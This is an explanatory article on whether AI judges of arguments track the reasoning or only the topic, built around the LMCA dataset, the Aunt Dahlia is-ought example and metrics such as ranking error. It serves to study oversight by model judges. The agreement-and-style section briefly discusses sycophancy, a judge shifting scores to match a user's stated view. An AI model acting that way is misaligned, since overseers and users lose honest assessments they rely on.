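# Whether language models respond to a specific argument or to its topic

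## The difference between answering an argument and answering its topic

People now use language models to assess reasoning, for example to mark essays, compare two answers, or look for flaws in a proposal. A model given such a task can work through what the argument says, or it can produce the objection or verdict that usually goes with the topic, much as a student who has prepared an essay on free will writes that essay whatever the exam question is. The two approaches often give the same answer, so it is hard to tell from the output which one the model used.

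A *model judge* is a language model that scores texts or chooses between them. The texts may come from other models or from people, as in *Debatable Intelligence* (2025), a benchmark built on debate speeches. Model judges are of interest partly because of *scalable oversight*, the search for ways to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot fully check themselves. Some of these methods use models to do part of the checking, and those models need to respond to the specific argument they are judging.

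### Aunt Dahlia's beliefs

Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, print an example where the two approaches come apart. The names are from P. G. Wodehouse's comic novels, and the argument runs roughly as follows:

- Premise 1: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
- Premise 2: Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
- Conclusion: Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

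An argument's *premises* are the statements it assumes, and its *conclusion* is the statement they support. An argument is *valid* if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, and this one is valid. A valid argument can still have false premises; if its premises are true, it is also *sound*.

The text around the argument claims that one can derive an "ought" from an "is", because both premises merely describe things (what someone believes, and whether her beliefs are true), while the conclusion is a moral obligation. A text like this, which makes a claim and gives reasons for it, is a *position*, and a text that argues against a position is a *critique*.

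The position conflicts with one of the best-known theses in moral philosophy. *More Bad News for the Logical Autonomy of Ethics* (Nelson, 2007) recounts that many philosophers since David Hume have thought it impossible to deduce an "ought" from an "is". A common explanation is that valid reasoning only unpacks what the premises already contain, so a moral word cannot appear in the conclusion unless it was in the premises. Anyone who has read a little of this literature therefore knows to look for a hidden "ought" in the premises of a supposed counterexample. The objection that the premises contain one is a *stock reply*, an objection or view that is common in writing on a topic but may not fit the argument at hand.

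One of the critiques in the dataset makes this reply. It grants that the argument is valid but objects that premise 1 already contains an "ought". Premise 1 does contain the word, but it only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes, which one could check by asking her. Someone who thinks Bertie should stay away from Madeline can accept the premise, and so can someone who thinks that no moral claim is true.

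A second critique looks almost the same but succeeds because it picks out premise 2, that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. Since she believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, anyone who asserts premise 2 is also asserting that he ought to. Premise 2 contains no moral words, so a reader scanning for "ought" will miss it.

This diagnosis is older than the dataset. In 1988 the philosopher Toomas Karmo discussed a twin of the argument, in which Alfie says that everyone ought to be sincere and everything Alfie says is true. Maitzen (1998), in *Closing the 'Is-Ought' Gap*, sets out Karmo's way of sorting the premises. Take an "ethical standard" to be a complete assignment of true or false to all the plainly ethical sentences. A sentence counts as ethical, in a given state of the world, if it is true under one standard and false under another. Now hold fixed the facts about Aunt Dahlia's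 mind and suppose that both premises are true. Switch to a standard under which Bertie has no duty to marry. The conclusion becomes false. Since the argument is valid, at least one premise must become false too. Premise 1 stays true, because her belief is the same as before. So premise 2 is the one that flips, and it is the ethical premise. (Had Aunt Dahlia held no moral beliefs at all, premise 2 would carry no ethical commitment, but then premise 1 would be false.)

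Maitzen thinks that Karmo's general classification fails for other examples, and philosophers still argue about the wider thesis. In a conference talk on a truth-based argument by Nelson, Pigden (2026) raises a related but more sophisticated objection than the failed one. He argues that on one account of truth, the "ought" in the premises is used as well as mentioned. A critic could build on that, but the critique in the dataset relies only on the appearance of the word in premise 1.

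Three of the dataset's expert raters scored both critiques on a scale from 0 to 1. The critique of premise 1 got overall ratings of 0.00, 0.00 and 0.05, while the critique of premise 2 got 0.95, 1.00 and 1.00. Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, rated the critique of premise 1 at 0.9.

The model wrote in its reasoning that premise 1 describes what someone believes, an observation that refutes the critique. Yet it then wrote that the premise "smuggles in normative content through the belief's content", and called this "a well-known fallacy in attempts to bridge the is-ought gap". Hidden oughts are a well-known problem in such attempts, but this premise doesn't contain one.

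The phrase "well-known fallacy" suggests that Opus 4 answered the topic, but one rating can't establish that. The model might have read the argument carelessly, matching the word "ought" without considering how the argument used it. Cooper and colleagues say more simply that the model reached a wrong conclusion without thinking very much. They call the failure fairly typical in kind, though it was also one of Opus 4's largest errors on the dataset, and they found that prompts with worked examples could get models to reason more thoroughly and avoid some of these failures. Opus 4 is no longer a current model. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 newer models agreed with the experts more closely, though still less than the estimated ceiling.

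### A two-way test

To find out what a judge is responding to, change one thing and hold the other still.

The first test changes the argument but keeps the topic. In the altered version, premise 1 reads "Bertie morally ought to do whatever he has promised to do", and premise 2 reads "Bertie has promised to marry Madeline". The conclusion, the claim that both premises are purely descriptive, and the critique that premise 1 already contains an "ought" all stay the same, the critique word for word. The critique is now right, because premise 1 asserts an obligation, so the critique's rating should rise from near 0 to near 1. A judge that scores by topic would have no reason to change the rating, since the topic is still Bertie, Madeline and the gap between "is" and "ought".

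The next test keeps the structure of the original argument and replaces its topic. The new topic can come from a thesis related to Hume's. Pigden (2025), *Barriers to Entailment*, a review of Gillian Russell's book of that name, lists several, including the rule that no claim about the future follows from claims about the past or present. Replacing "morally ought to" with "will" gives this argument: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie will marry Madeline; everything she believes is true; therefore Bertie will marry Madeline. The position is now that this derives the future from the present, and the critique is that premise 1 already contains a "will". The critique makes the same mistake as before, because premise 1 reports a belief that Aunt Dahlia holds now, and premise 2 is the one whose truth depends on what happens later. The puzzle about "will" is probably much less common in models' training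 text than the puzzle about "ought", so a model has less of a ready-made reply. A judge that follows the reasoning should still give the critique a score near 0.

Each half of the test yields a number. *Argument sensitivity* is how much a verdict changes when the argument's soundness changes and its topic does not. *Topic sensitivity* is how much a verdict changes when the topic changes and the argument's structure and soundness do not. "Soundness" has a looser sense here than in logic: it means that the text under judgement succeeds at what it sets out to do, which for a critique means damaging the position. With $n$ pairs that differ only in soundness, and $m$ pairs that differ only in topic:

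$$\text{argument sensitivity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(s_i^{\text{succeeds}} - s_i^{\text{fails}}\right)$$

$$\text{topic sensitivity} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left|s_j^{\text{topic A}} - s_j^{\text{topic B}}\right|$$

where $s$ is the judge's score. The argument measure keeps its sign, so a judge earns nothing by moving in the wrong direction. The topic measure uses absolute values, because a rise on one pair would otherwise cancel a fall on another.

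The ratings below are invented. They show what the test would look like for a judge that reads the argument and for one that does not.

| Invented case | Does the critique succeed? | Judge that reads the argument | Judge that does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Ought", premise 1 reports a belief | No | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| "Ought", premise 1 asserts a duty | Yes | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| "Will", premise 1 reports a belief | No | 0.10 | 0.40 |
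| "Will", premise 1 makes a prediction | Yes | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| **Argument sensitivity** | | **0.85** | **0.00** |
| **Topic sensitivity** | | **0.05** | **0.55** |

For the judge that reads the argument, the score rises by 0.90 on the "ought" pair and 0.80 on the "will" pair, an average of 0.85. For the other judge, the changes are +0.05 and −0.05, an average of 0. Its scores drop by 0.50 and 0.60 when "ought" becomes "will", an average of 0.55. Its answers are *topic-driven responses*, meaning that they depend on an argument's subject rather than its content.

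Real judges will be less clear-cut than this. A judge that gives every text 0.5 scores zero on both measures because it responds to neither the topic nor the argument. A judge can also score high on both, for instance because it reads carefully but knows more about some subjects than others. High topic sensitivity alone is therefore weak evidence of a problem, and low argument sensitivity is more worrying. Scores also vary when nothing relevant has changed, and taking absolute values makes this variation look like topic sensitivity. A fair test needs a baseline, such as how much the score changes when the same argument is slightly reworded.

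### Agreement, deference and style

Three other habits can make a judge seem to ignore the argument, and each requires a different change to the text.

A judge may favour conclusions it agrees with. This differs from responding to the topic, because it depends on which side an argument takes within one topic. A judge with a view on immigration would give different scores to two equally good arguments, one for open borders and one against. Psychologists call this tendency belief bias and have long studied it in people. A test for it would reverse the conclusion and keep the quality of the reasoning as close as possible. For model judges, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports that a judge's prior beliefs play a significant role on subjective questions. It does not settle how much those beliefs still affect ratings when the judge is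 told to rate only particular qualities of the arguments.

Sycophancy, or deference to the user, depends on who is asking. A researcher can test for it by keeping the argument and topic fixed, having the user say "I find this convincing" in one version and "I don't buy this" in another, and checking whether the score changes to match. Cooper and colleagues mention sycophancy as one reason a more capable model could be a worse judge, if its developers trained it harder to please people. It's an unlikely explanation for the Aunt Dahlia rating, because the study's baseline prompt contains an argument, a critique and scoring instructions, with no hint of what the user thinks.

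Preference for a style is harder to rule out. *Debatable Intelligence* notes research showing that model judges favour longer answers and put too much weight on style and grammar. *Neither Valid nor Reliable* (2025), a paper on the weaknesses of model judges, adds that models often mix up separate criteria, such as fluency and relevance, so that a score for one partly measures the other. Opus 4 praised the failing critique as "extremely clear and concise". The experts also gave it full marks for clarity, but rated its strength at 0.00, 0.00 and 0.10. Perhaps the critique's clarity raised the model's rating of its strength. Having the model rate a clumsily written version with the same content would help test this.

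These habits can combine. A model might favor one view on a topic, have learned the stock reply that supports it, and prefer that reply in the polished wording most common in its training data. A study that finds low argument sensitivity shows that the judge isn't responding to the argument, but the study needs the further comparisons to show what the judge is responding to instead.

### Judging a conclusion and judging an argument

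None of this means that a judge should forget everything it believes. Whether prior belief is a fault depends on the question.

Prior belief should affect how likely a reader thinks a conclusion is to be true. In its odds form, Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds on a claim by a factor for how strongly new evidence favours it. An argument isn't quite evidence in the usual sense, but the same reasoning applies well enough. If an argument deserves a factor of 5, a reader who started at 1% (odds of 1 to 99) should end at about 5% (5 to 99), and a reader who started at 50% (1 to 1) should end at about 83% (5 to 1). Their different starting points justify their disagreement about the conclusion, but they should agree about the strength of the argument, because it multiplied the odds by 5 in both cases. A judge who is asked to rate the argument and gives it a low score because the conclusion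 remains improbable has rated the conclusion instead.

The rubric behind the expert ratings sets aside raters' own views of the position. It asks them to imagine that they initially found the position compelling, then judge by what proportion the critique should reduce their confidence. A critique that lowers it from full confidence to 0.75 has refuted a quarter of the position. The rubric also gives no credit for appeals to authority. If a position defends dualism, the view that the mind is more than the physical, a critique that consists only of the claim that most philosophers reject dualism gets a strength of 0. Philosophers' opinions are good evidence about whether dualism is true, but they aren't a flaw in the argument for it.

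A judge may fairly use beliefs about a conclusion when assessing an argument. If a valid argument has a conclusion that is almost certainly false, at least one of its premises is almost certainly false too, which is a reason to look harder. Similarly, in the Aunt Dahlia case, if the is-ought thesis is right, the premises must contain an ethical commitment somewhere. But the thesis doesn't identify which premise contains it. Opus 4 was right that the argument fails to bridge the is-ought gap, but it gave 0.9 to a critique that put the fault in the wrong premise.

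A "good argument" can be one that is logically cogent or one that is rhetorically effective, meaning that it succeeds with its audience. *Argument Quality Assessment in the Age of Instruction-Following Large Language Models* (Wachsmuth, Lapesa and colleagues, 2024) surveys a field that distinguishes the two. Studies in the survey found that the audience's traits and existing views often matter more to persuasion than the argument's language does. A judge should therefore consider an audience's beliefs when predicting what will persuade it, but not when assessing whether the premises support the conclusion.

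Cooper and colleagues bet that, in philosophy, people can agree about arguments more easily than about bottom-line answers, and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI capabilities, describes their dataset in the same terms. In a trial where several experts rated the same critiques and then discussed them, they largely agreed on the strength of one critique despite holding opposite views on whether its conclusion was correct. Some critiques are harder to judge separately from the topic. When a position rests on the claim that God exists and a critique simply denies it, a rater more or less has to take a side. Other critiques present a case and invite the reader to share an intuition about it, and one of the three large disagreements that remained after discussion was about how compelling such a case was. Still, the raters found that differences in how they interpreted the texts caused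 much more disagreement than differences in their bottom-line views did.

### When the stock reply is right

Objections become stock objections partly because they often work. That creates a problem for anyone trying to measure whether a judge reads.

Cooper and colleagues describe a speaker, Alice, who proposes utilitarianism as a moral theory. Bob replies with a standard objection that is hard to dispute, which is that utilitarianism struggles with cases of infinite utility. His reply is a sensible counterargument if Alice's statement leaves such cases open, but it is nearly irrelevant if she has explicitly restricted her claim to finite settings. The topic and Bob's words are the same in both cases, so the value of his reply depends on whether Alice's text contains that restriction. A judge that always gives the infinity objection a high score will be right in the first case and wrong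 in the second, and a test containing only the first case would make it look like a good judge.

Under the rubric, raters read a position fairly literally, and a critique gets no credit for attacking a view that isn't part of the position, even if people on that side tend to hold it. In one example, the position is only that the single transferable vote, a system in which voters rank the candidates, resists tactical voting better than first-past-the-post. A critic answers that it is more likely to elect extreme candidates. That may well be true, and it would belong in almost any general discussion of voting systems. But it scores zero for centrality, the rubric's measure of how much the attacked claims matter to the position, because the position doesn't include a claim that the system is better overall.

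The invented table has the same problem. In its second row, premise 1 does assert a duty, so both judges are right to give 0.95. Of the two "ought" rows, only the first shows that one judge ignores the argument, because the familiar objection doesn't fit there. A test made up of cases like the second row would give that judge full marks.

Cooper and colleagues found something similar when models write critiques instead of scoring them. The models occasionally seem to make a correct point "by accident", then follow it with text that shows they haven't understood it. The raters disagreed about how much credit such a critique should get.

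## How closely models' ratings of arguments match experts' ratings

The Aunt Dahlia critiques come from LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), a dataset that Cooper and colleagues built to measure how well models judge arguments. A model reads a position and a critique, then scores the critique, and is evaluated on how closely its scores match those of human experts. This is an indirect test of whether the model followed the argument or reacted to its topic. The experts gave low scores to critiques that suit the topic but miss the argument, so a model that favors stock replies should disagree with them.

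### Why the experts rate arguments

LMCA covers what its creators call *conceptual* questions, which people can make progress on by arguing even though nobody has a checkable answer or an agreed method for finding one. One example is whether humans have free will. Whether a chemical causes cancer isn't a conceptual question, because experiments can settle it. Many practical questions combine both kinds. For example, a mathematician can prove that no voting rule satisfies a given list of conditions, but people still have to argue about which conditions a rule ought to satisfy.

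It is hard to test a model on philosophical questions because they have no answer key. A test that marked models on whether they accept utilitarianism would mostly measure whether they share the examiner's opinions. Cooper and colleagues therefore have models judge arguments instead. They concede that this approach is hard to justify theoretically, and their evidence for it is mainly historical. Philosophers have settled few of their big debates, but people on both sides often agree on which arguments matter, and textbooks mostly teach arguments.

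They also think it can be easier to assess an argument one quality at a time. Besides raising infinite utilities, Bob could object to utilitarianism by arguing that consequences aren't all that matters, and point to trolley problems, where people's reactions seem to depend on more than the outcome. This objection challenges something more central to utilitarianism, but it will always rest on an appeal to intuition. The infinity objection is less central but much harder to dispute, and a single score would hide this difference.

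By September 2025 the dataset held 951 critiques of 442 positions, on topics including AI safety, decision theory, ethics, philosophy of mind and politics. Of the positions, 168 came from books, 108 from magazines, blogs and online forums, and 68 mainly from models. The rest came from volunteers' philosophy coursework, other datasets and the researchers themselves.

Models also wrote about half of the critiques. The researchers had models produce a large number and had their best model judges score all of them. They then picked by hand from the critiques that the judges disagreed on and those that the best judges scored highly, rightly or wrongly. Judges therefore probably do worse on LMCA than they would on an ordinary sample of critiques.

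Emery Cooper, the primary rater, scored nearly all of the critiques, and five colleagues also scored some of them. Scoring a critique of a short position took about 5 to 15 minutes. Except in some early cases, the raters couldn't see where a critique came from, although they could often tell when a model had written it.

### Seven scores

Raters give each critique seven scores between 0 and 1:

- *Centrality*: how badly the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false.
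- *Strength*: how far the critique refutes those claims.
- *Correctness*: what proportion of the critique is true.
- *Clarity*: how precisely a careful reader can pin down what it means.
- *Dead weight*: how much of it contributes nothing to an argument.
- *Single issue*: whether it keeps to one point.
- *Overall*: how good it is, all things considered.

The overall score starts from centrality multiplied by strength, which estimates how much of the position the critique refutes. Raters then adjust it for insight, clarity and errors. The product is more reliable than either part, because it is often unclear which claim a critique is attacking. In one example, a critic argues that approval voting, in which voters can back as many candidates as they like, still forces people to think strategically. One rater gave this a centrality of 0.50 and a strength of 0.67, while another gave 0.34 and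 0.94. The products are close, at about 0.34 and 0.32, and both raters gave an overall score of 0.35.

A critique can consist entirely of true statements and still get an overall score of 0 if none of them weakens the position. For instance, true remarks about utilitarianism may not weaken a particular argument for it.

### Rules that mark down stock replies

Several of the rubric's rules catch critiques that someone could write after reading only a position's title.

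As in the voting example, the rubric gives a critique no credit for centrality if it attacks a view the position doesn't contain. The rubric also includes a subtler case. The position is that AI agents can remember everything, which makes them potentially very dangerous. The critic replies that remembering everything doesn't *necessarily* make an agent dangerous, and describes a harmless one. The reply is on topic and may well prove its point, so its strength can be fairly high. But its centrality is very low, because one harmless example doesn't refute a claim about what could be dangerous, and a judge has to notice the word "potentially" to see this.

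Generic points get low scores for strength. A critique that only says "The position does not justify its claims" should usually get 0, since it would fit almost any text. A point should also usually get 0 if it is "priced in", meaning that anyone who held the position would obviously already know it. For example, if a position recommends a policy because of some advantage, the reply that the policy could have downsides should get 0 unless the critic names one. The same reply would score higher against a position that recommended *every* policy with that advantage, because the writer of that position seems to have overlooked downsides.

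Empty phrases count as dead weight. The rubric's example is a critic complaining that a position "doesn't engage with the nuanced complexities of the issue" without saying which complexities. Changing the subject also counts. Suppose a critic disputes the claim that deceptive alignment (an AI system behaving as if it shared its developers' goals while pursuing others) is plausible. If the critic adds that the real issues with AI are things like the amplification of bias, the addition is dead weight, even though the remark is common in debates about AI.

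LMCA's raters don't mark a critique down for being familiar. They imagine they haven't seen any objections to the position before, so they give full credit to a famous objection that works. A judge therefore can't do well on LMCA just by marking down stock objections, because it has to work out which ones apply to the position.

### Turning ratings into a measure of agreement

The main measure in the 2025 paper is the *weighted pairwise ranking error*. It takes two critiques of the same position and checks whether the judge prefers the same one as the expert. Say the expert gives critiques $i$ and $j$ overall scores $r_i > r_j$, and the judge gives them $\hat{r}_i$ and $\hat{r}_j$. The error on the pair is

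$$
L_{ij} = (r_i - r_j) \times
\begin{cases}
0 & \text{if } \hat{r}_i > \hat{r}_j \\
\tfrac{1}{2} & \text{if } \hat{r}_i = \hat{r}_j \\
1 & \text{if } \hat{r}_i < \hat{r}_j
\end{cases}
$$

A judge's result is the average over the pairs within each position, and then over positions, with lower being better. The factor $r_i - r_j$ makes the penalty very small when a judge swaps two critiques that the expert scored 0.45 and 0.43.

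Cooper gave the Aunt Dahlia critique of premise 1 an overall score of 0.00 and the critique of premise 2 a score of 1.00, so the gap is as wide as it can be. Here is how four invented judges would do on the pair:

| Invented judge | Critique of premise 1 (fails) | Critique of premise 2 (succeeds) | Ranking error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers the stock reply | 0.90 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Scores both the same | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
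| Slightly prefers the right one | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| Matches the expert | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The last two judges get the same result, although one of them rates a worthless critique 0.90. That judge receives no penalty because it rates the good critique slightly higher. Claude Opus 4's actual rating of 0.9 for the failed critique would also receive no penalty if the model rated the successful one anything above 0.9. A model can therefore have a low ranking error and very low argument sensitivity.

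The ranking error compares pairs of critiques that attack the same position, so both critiques in a pair share a topic. A judge whose scores depended only on that topic would score them equally and, on average, do no better than chance. Any judge that reliably beats chance must therefore be responding to something in the critiques themselves, though that could be their length, their style or how familiar the objection sounds.

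Cooper and colleagues also use a *custom weighted loss*, which does punish inflated scores. It compares the judge's scores directly with the expert's. The difference in overall score makes up half of the loss, and the difference in centrality times strength makes up a fifth. Clarity and correctness count for a tenth each, dead weight and single issue for a twentieth each. (If the expert found a critique very unclear, only clarity and the overall score count.)

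On the failed Aunt Dahlia critique, Opus 4 agreed with Cooper about clarity, dead weight and single issue. It was off by 0.9 on the overall score, by 0.9 on the product and by 1.0 on correctness, which gives a loss of

$$
0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 1.0 = 0.73
$$

Its average loss over the dataset was 0.242, so this was an unusually bad miss.

A weakness of such measures is that the loss of a judge who understands nothing and gives every critique the same score depends on how close that score happens to be to the experts' average, which is a bit over 0.3. The problem is serious enough that only a few of the best models in 2025 beat a constant guess at the average on mean squared error, another obvious measure.

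### Results in 2025

Cooper and colleagues measured the ranking error of about 40 models against Cooper's ratings, using 856 pairs of critiques from 255 positions. None of these models is current.

| Judge | Ranking error (95% margin) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.080 (±0.016) |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 (±0.017) |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.099 (±0.017) |
| GPT-4o | 0.146 (±0.024) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.158 (±0.024) |
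| Random scores | 0.173 (±0.016) |

An error of 0.080 is larger than it sounds because the scale is short. Choosing between two critiques at random loses half the gap between them on average, so the random result implies an average gap of about 0.35. A judge that got every pair backwards would lose roughly that much. GPT-5 lost a little under a quarter of the average gap, and GPT-4o lost about two fifths. The weakest models on the list did no better than random, as would be expected of a judge that responded only to the topic.

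Newer and larger models generally matched the experts' ratings more closely. Cooper and colleagues hadn't assumed this would happen, because models learn from bad philosophy as well as good. The researchers also thought that safety training might make a model less willing to question widely accepted ideas, and so worse at judging arguments.

"Thinking", in which a model reasons at length before it answers, hardly helped. It lowered Opus 4.1's error from 0.090 to 0.086 and raised Claude Sonnet 4's from 0.098 to 0.112, and both changes are small next to the margins of error. The basic prompt already told models to think step by step, so the test compared some reasoning with more reasoning. The researchers' best guess is that companies train this ability mainly on maths and code, where answers are easy to check, and that it doesn't carry over to philosophy. Another possible reason comes from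 the Aunt Dahlia case, where Opus 4 stated the fact that refutes the critique but didn't take it into account. Longer reasoning may not prevent that kind of mistake.

Experts don't agree perfectly with each other either, so the fair comparison is with a second expert. Three of Cooper's colleagues each rated over a hundred of the same critiques. On the custom weighted loss, all three came closer to Cooper's first ratings than GPT-5 did:

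| Second expert | Critiques in common | Expert's loss | GPT-5's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caspar Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Alexander Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |
| Linh Chi Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |

The trial in which several experts rated the same 52 critiques and then discussed them for seven to eight hours had a similar result. Even before the discussion, the experts' ratings were closer to the group's eventual average (losses of 0.081 to 0.127) than GPT-5's were (0.169). This comparison favors the experts somewhat, since each of them contributed to the average. The experts also made far fewer ranking errors, but with so few critiques, GPT-5's margin of error on that measure was as large as its score.

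In 2025 the best model was a worse judge than a second expert, though not drastically worse. The models may look slightly better than they were, because Cooper reviewed the ratings on which she differed most from the strongest model judges. That was a sensible way to catch mistakes, but it could have pulled some ratings towards the models' ratings.

### The state of things in 2026

By August 2026, LMCA had grown to 560 positions and 1,461 critiques, with 2,140 ratings. According to Epoch AI, its headline score is now the Pearson correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. A Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line when plotted against each other. It is 1 when the points lie exactly on an upward-sloping line and 0 when there is no linear trend. Cooper and colleagues estimate that an ideal judge would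 score about 85, because the human ratings are noisy.

The new measure is stricter with the judge that gave 0.90 and 0.95 because it pools critiques from the whole dataset. Rating a worthless critique 0.90 lowers a judge's score if the judge rates good critiques elsewhere below that. The measure still doesn't penalize a uniform bias, so a judge that compressed the experts' ratings into the range from 0.9 to 1.0, keeping them in proportion, would score 100.

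Pooling also has a drawback for studying topic-driven judging. In the 2025 version of the dataset, many positions had only bad critiques. A judge could therefore achieve some correlation by learning which sorts of position attract bad critiques, even if it couldn't tell apart any two critiques of the same position. A judge can't reduce its ranking error this way, so that older measure is better for this purpose.

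LMCA scores count for 60% of the Conceptual Reasoning Index, which Cooper and colleagues introduced in August 2026. Two other benchmarks, ACCoRD and DTBench, count for 20% each. ACCoRD tests whether a model's stated beliefs and preferences are consistent, for example whether it gives "A" at least as high a probability as "A and B". A model with entirely conventional opinions could be perfectly consistent. DTBench has multiple-choice questions on decision theory, the study of rational choice, and covers cases where someone can predict the model's behaviour or where the model interacts with copies of itself. Neither benchmark tests whether a model can judge arguments.

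The top model in August was Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which scored 73.6 (±2.1) on the index, against an estimated ceiling of about 91. This is not its LMCA score, but it does put a floor under it. Even with full marks on the other two benchmarks, Opus 5 would have needed

$$
\frac{73.6 - 0.2 \times 100 - 0.2 \times 100}{0.6} = 56
$$

on LMCA to reach that total. Its actual LMCA score was probably higher than 56, because no model was close to full marks on ACCoRD. It was also lower than 85, since the best LMCA scores were still well below the ceiling.

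Index scores rose in a roughly straight line from late 2024 to August 2026, with no sign of levelling off. Claude Fable 5, another Anthropic model, answered 98% of DTBench's questions correctly, so further gains have to come mostly from LMCA and ACCoRD. Cooper and colleagues loosely estimate that LMCA will start to saturate around August 2027.

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* later measured a ranking error of 0.050 for Claude Opus 4.8 on the old scale, compared with 0.080 for GPT-5 the year before. The later result comes from a small, different sample, so the comparison gives only a rough idea of the progress.

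### A judge trained on the experts' ratings

Their main project tested whether a model could learn from the experts' ratings. They fine-tuned (further trained) Qwen 3.6-27B, a model anyone can download, on part of LMCA.

The resulting judge reads the position and the critique and, without writing out any reasoning, assigns a probability to each digit from 0 to 9 as the next thing to write. Its rating is the average of the digits, weighted by those probabilities. This method gives the same rating every time, and it let the researchers train on the experts' ratings alone, without asking them to write out their reasoning for each critique. The training pushed the probabilities towards a bell curve centred on the expert's rating. Training only on the average would have let the model produce a middling rating by splitting its probability between the two extremes.

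Before any fine-tuning, leaving out the written reasoning raised Qwen's ranking error only slightly, from 0.100 to 0.108. Opus 4.8's error rose more, from 0.050 to 0.065.

The researchers split the data into training and test sets in five different ways. Fine-tuning improved the ratings of unseen critiques every time, and closed about half of the gap between the original Qwen and Opus 4.8. Most of the improvement came from bad critiques. On one test set, *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* gives these figures for critiques that the expert rated at 0.1 or less:

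| Author of the critiques | Number | Original model: average score | Original model: share scored 0.9 or more | Trained judge: share scored 0.9 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model | 58 | 0.72 | 29% | 0% |
| A person | 42 | 0.62 | 10% | 0% |

The original model rated both groups of critiques far too highly, but it gave top marks to worthless critiques about three times as often when a model had written them. That ratio is imprecise because it rests on small counts, roughly 17 model-written critiques and 4 others.

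The researchers offer two explanations. The original model may have treated fluent, confident prose as a sign of quality. Or the cause may be how the dataset was built, since the model-written critiques were included partly because other judges had overrated them or disagreed about them. The researchers consider this selection fairly weak, and nobody chose the critiques to fool Qwen in particular. A third explanation fits the figures equally well. A model that can't produce a specific objection to a position may give the usual objection to the topic, and a judge trained on much the same text may rate that objection highly because it is the usual one, which would make the judging topic-driven.

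To test the style explanation, the researchers had the trained judge rate reworded versions and Mandarin translations of the critiques. The judge gave the reworded versions almost the same ratings as the original critiques, and kept its advantage over the original model on them. The Mandarin results were less clear, with the trained judge doing worse than the original model in two of the five splits.

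The researchers suspect they stopped training too early. When they reran one split with twelve passes through the training data instead of three, the error fell from 0.076 to 0.053 in English and from 0.084 to 0.055 in Mandarin. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that longer training would fix the two bad splits, because in the split they reran, the trained judge had already beaten the original model in Mandarin after three passes.

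The rewording check makes it unlikely that the judge merely memorised the wording of its training examples. It can't distinguish a judge that follows arguments from one that recognises stock replies, because a stock reply is still a stock reply after rewording or translation. The failed Aunt Dahlia critique, translated into Mandarin, would still claim that premise 1 contains an "ought". *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* gives a similar caveat about superficial cues that remain after a paraphrase. For example, rewording a critique also barely changed the original Qwen's ratings, yet Qwen still gave worthless critiques an average of 0.62 or 0.72. The check does provide the baseline that a test of topic sensitivity needs.

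### Debate speeches and short arguments

*Debatable Intelligence* compared models' ratings with human ratings of 631 speeches on 76 debate topics. Fifteen people had rated each speech from 1 to 5 on whether it was a good opening speech in support of its topic. Some models agreed with individual raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other.

The strongest models ranked the speeches in much the same order as people did, but gave lower scores, especially to machine-written speeches. Qwen-72B gave speeches from GPT-2, a weak early model, an average of about 1.5, almost two points below the human average. When the researchers added new speeches by GPT-4.1, all five model judges rated them above speeches by expert human debaters. No people rated the new speeches, so it isn't clear whether the judges were right or just had a preference for GPT-4.1's style. As in LMCA, a text's author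 strongly predicts its quality here, so a judge could rank the speeches fairly well by recognising which system wrote each one.

Comparing arguments within a topic removes some of the easy cues. Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026), in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, had 12 open-weight models choose the better of two arguments on the same topic. They considered logic, rhetoric and helpfulness in resolving a disagreement separately. From many such choices, a statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model infers a strength $\gamma$ for each argument, so that

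$$
P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma_i + \gamma_j}
$$

The best model, Llama-70B, reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.493 with human choices, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Its argument strengths correlated with those from the human data at 0.327 to 0.477, depending on the type of correlation. Only one crowdworker judged each pair, so it is impossible to tell how much of the disagreement comes from noise in the human answers. The models gave different answers across three runs in fewer than 7.75% of cases, but as with Qwen and the paraphrases, this consistency does not show that their judgments are accurate.

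*ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) turns 33 existing datasets into 46 tasks. Nine of them concern the quality of arguments, such as picking the better of two or spotting a claim that needs revision. DeepSeek-R1-32B, an open model, got an average F1 score of 0.40 on these nine tasks with examples in the prompt. (F1 combines the share of right cases a model finds with the share of its answers that are right, and 1 is perfect.) Cooper and colleagues describe some of the datasets as relatively shallow because their arguments are only one or two sentences long.

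LMCA's experts rated how well a critique answers one particular text, which makes LMCA better suited to testing whether models respond to an argument or to its topic. People can judge that a speech is good, or that one short argument is better than another, without considering whether it answers anything specific.

### Agreement for the wrong reason

Even on LMCA, a judge can agree with the experts without following the arguments. Quality and authorship are correlated in the dataset. The model-written critiques are disproportionately weak, while the long ones written by the researchers are almost always strong and have a distinctive style. Cooper and colleagues suspect that a model could do well just by picking up on such differences. Suppose a position has two critiques, a researcher's long one, rated 0.80, and a model's short one, rated 0.10. A judge that used only authorship or only length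 to rank them would have no ranking error on that pair.

A judge that simply favours longer answers would rank the two Aunt Dahlia critiques correctly. The successful critique is more than three times as long as the other, because it explains why premise 2 amounts to an "ought" claim. The pair is otherwise close to an ideal comparison, since both critiques open with the same sentence and then identify different premises as the flaw.

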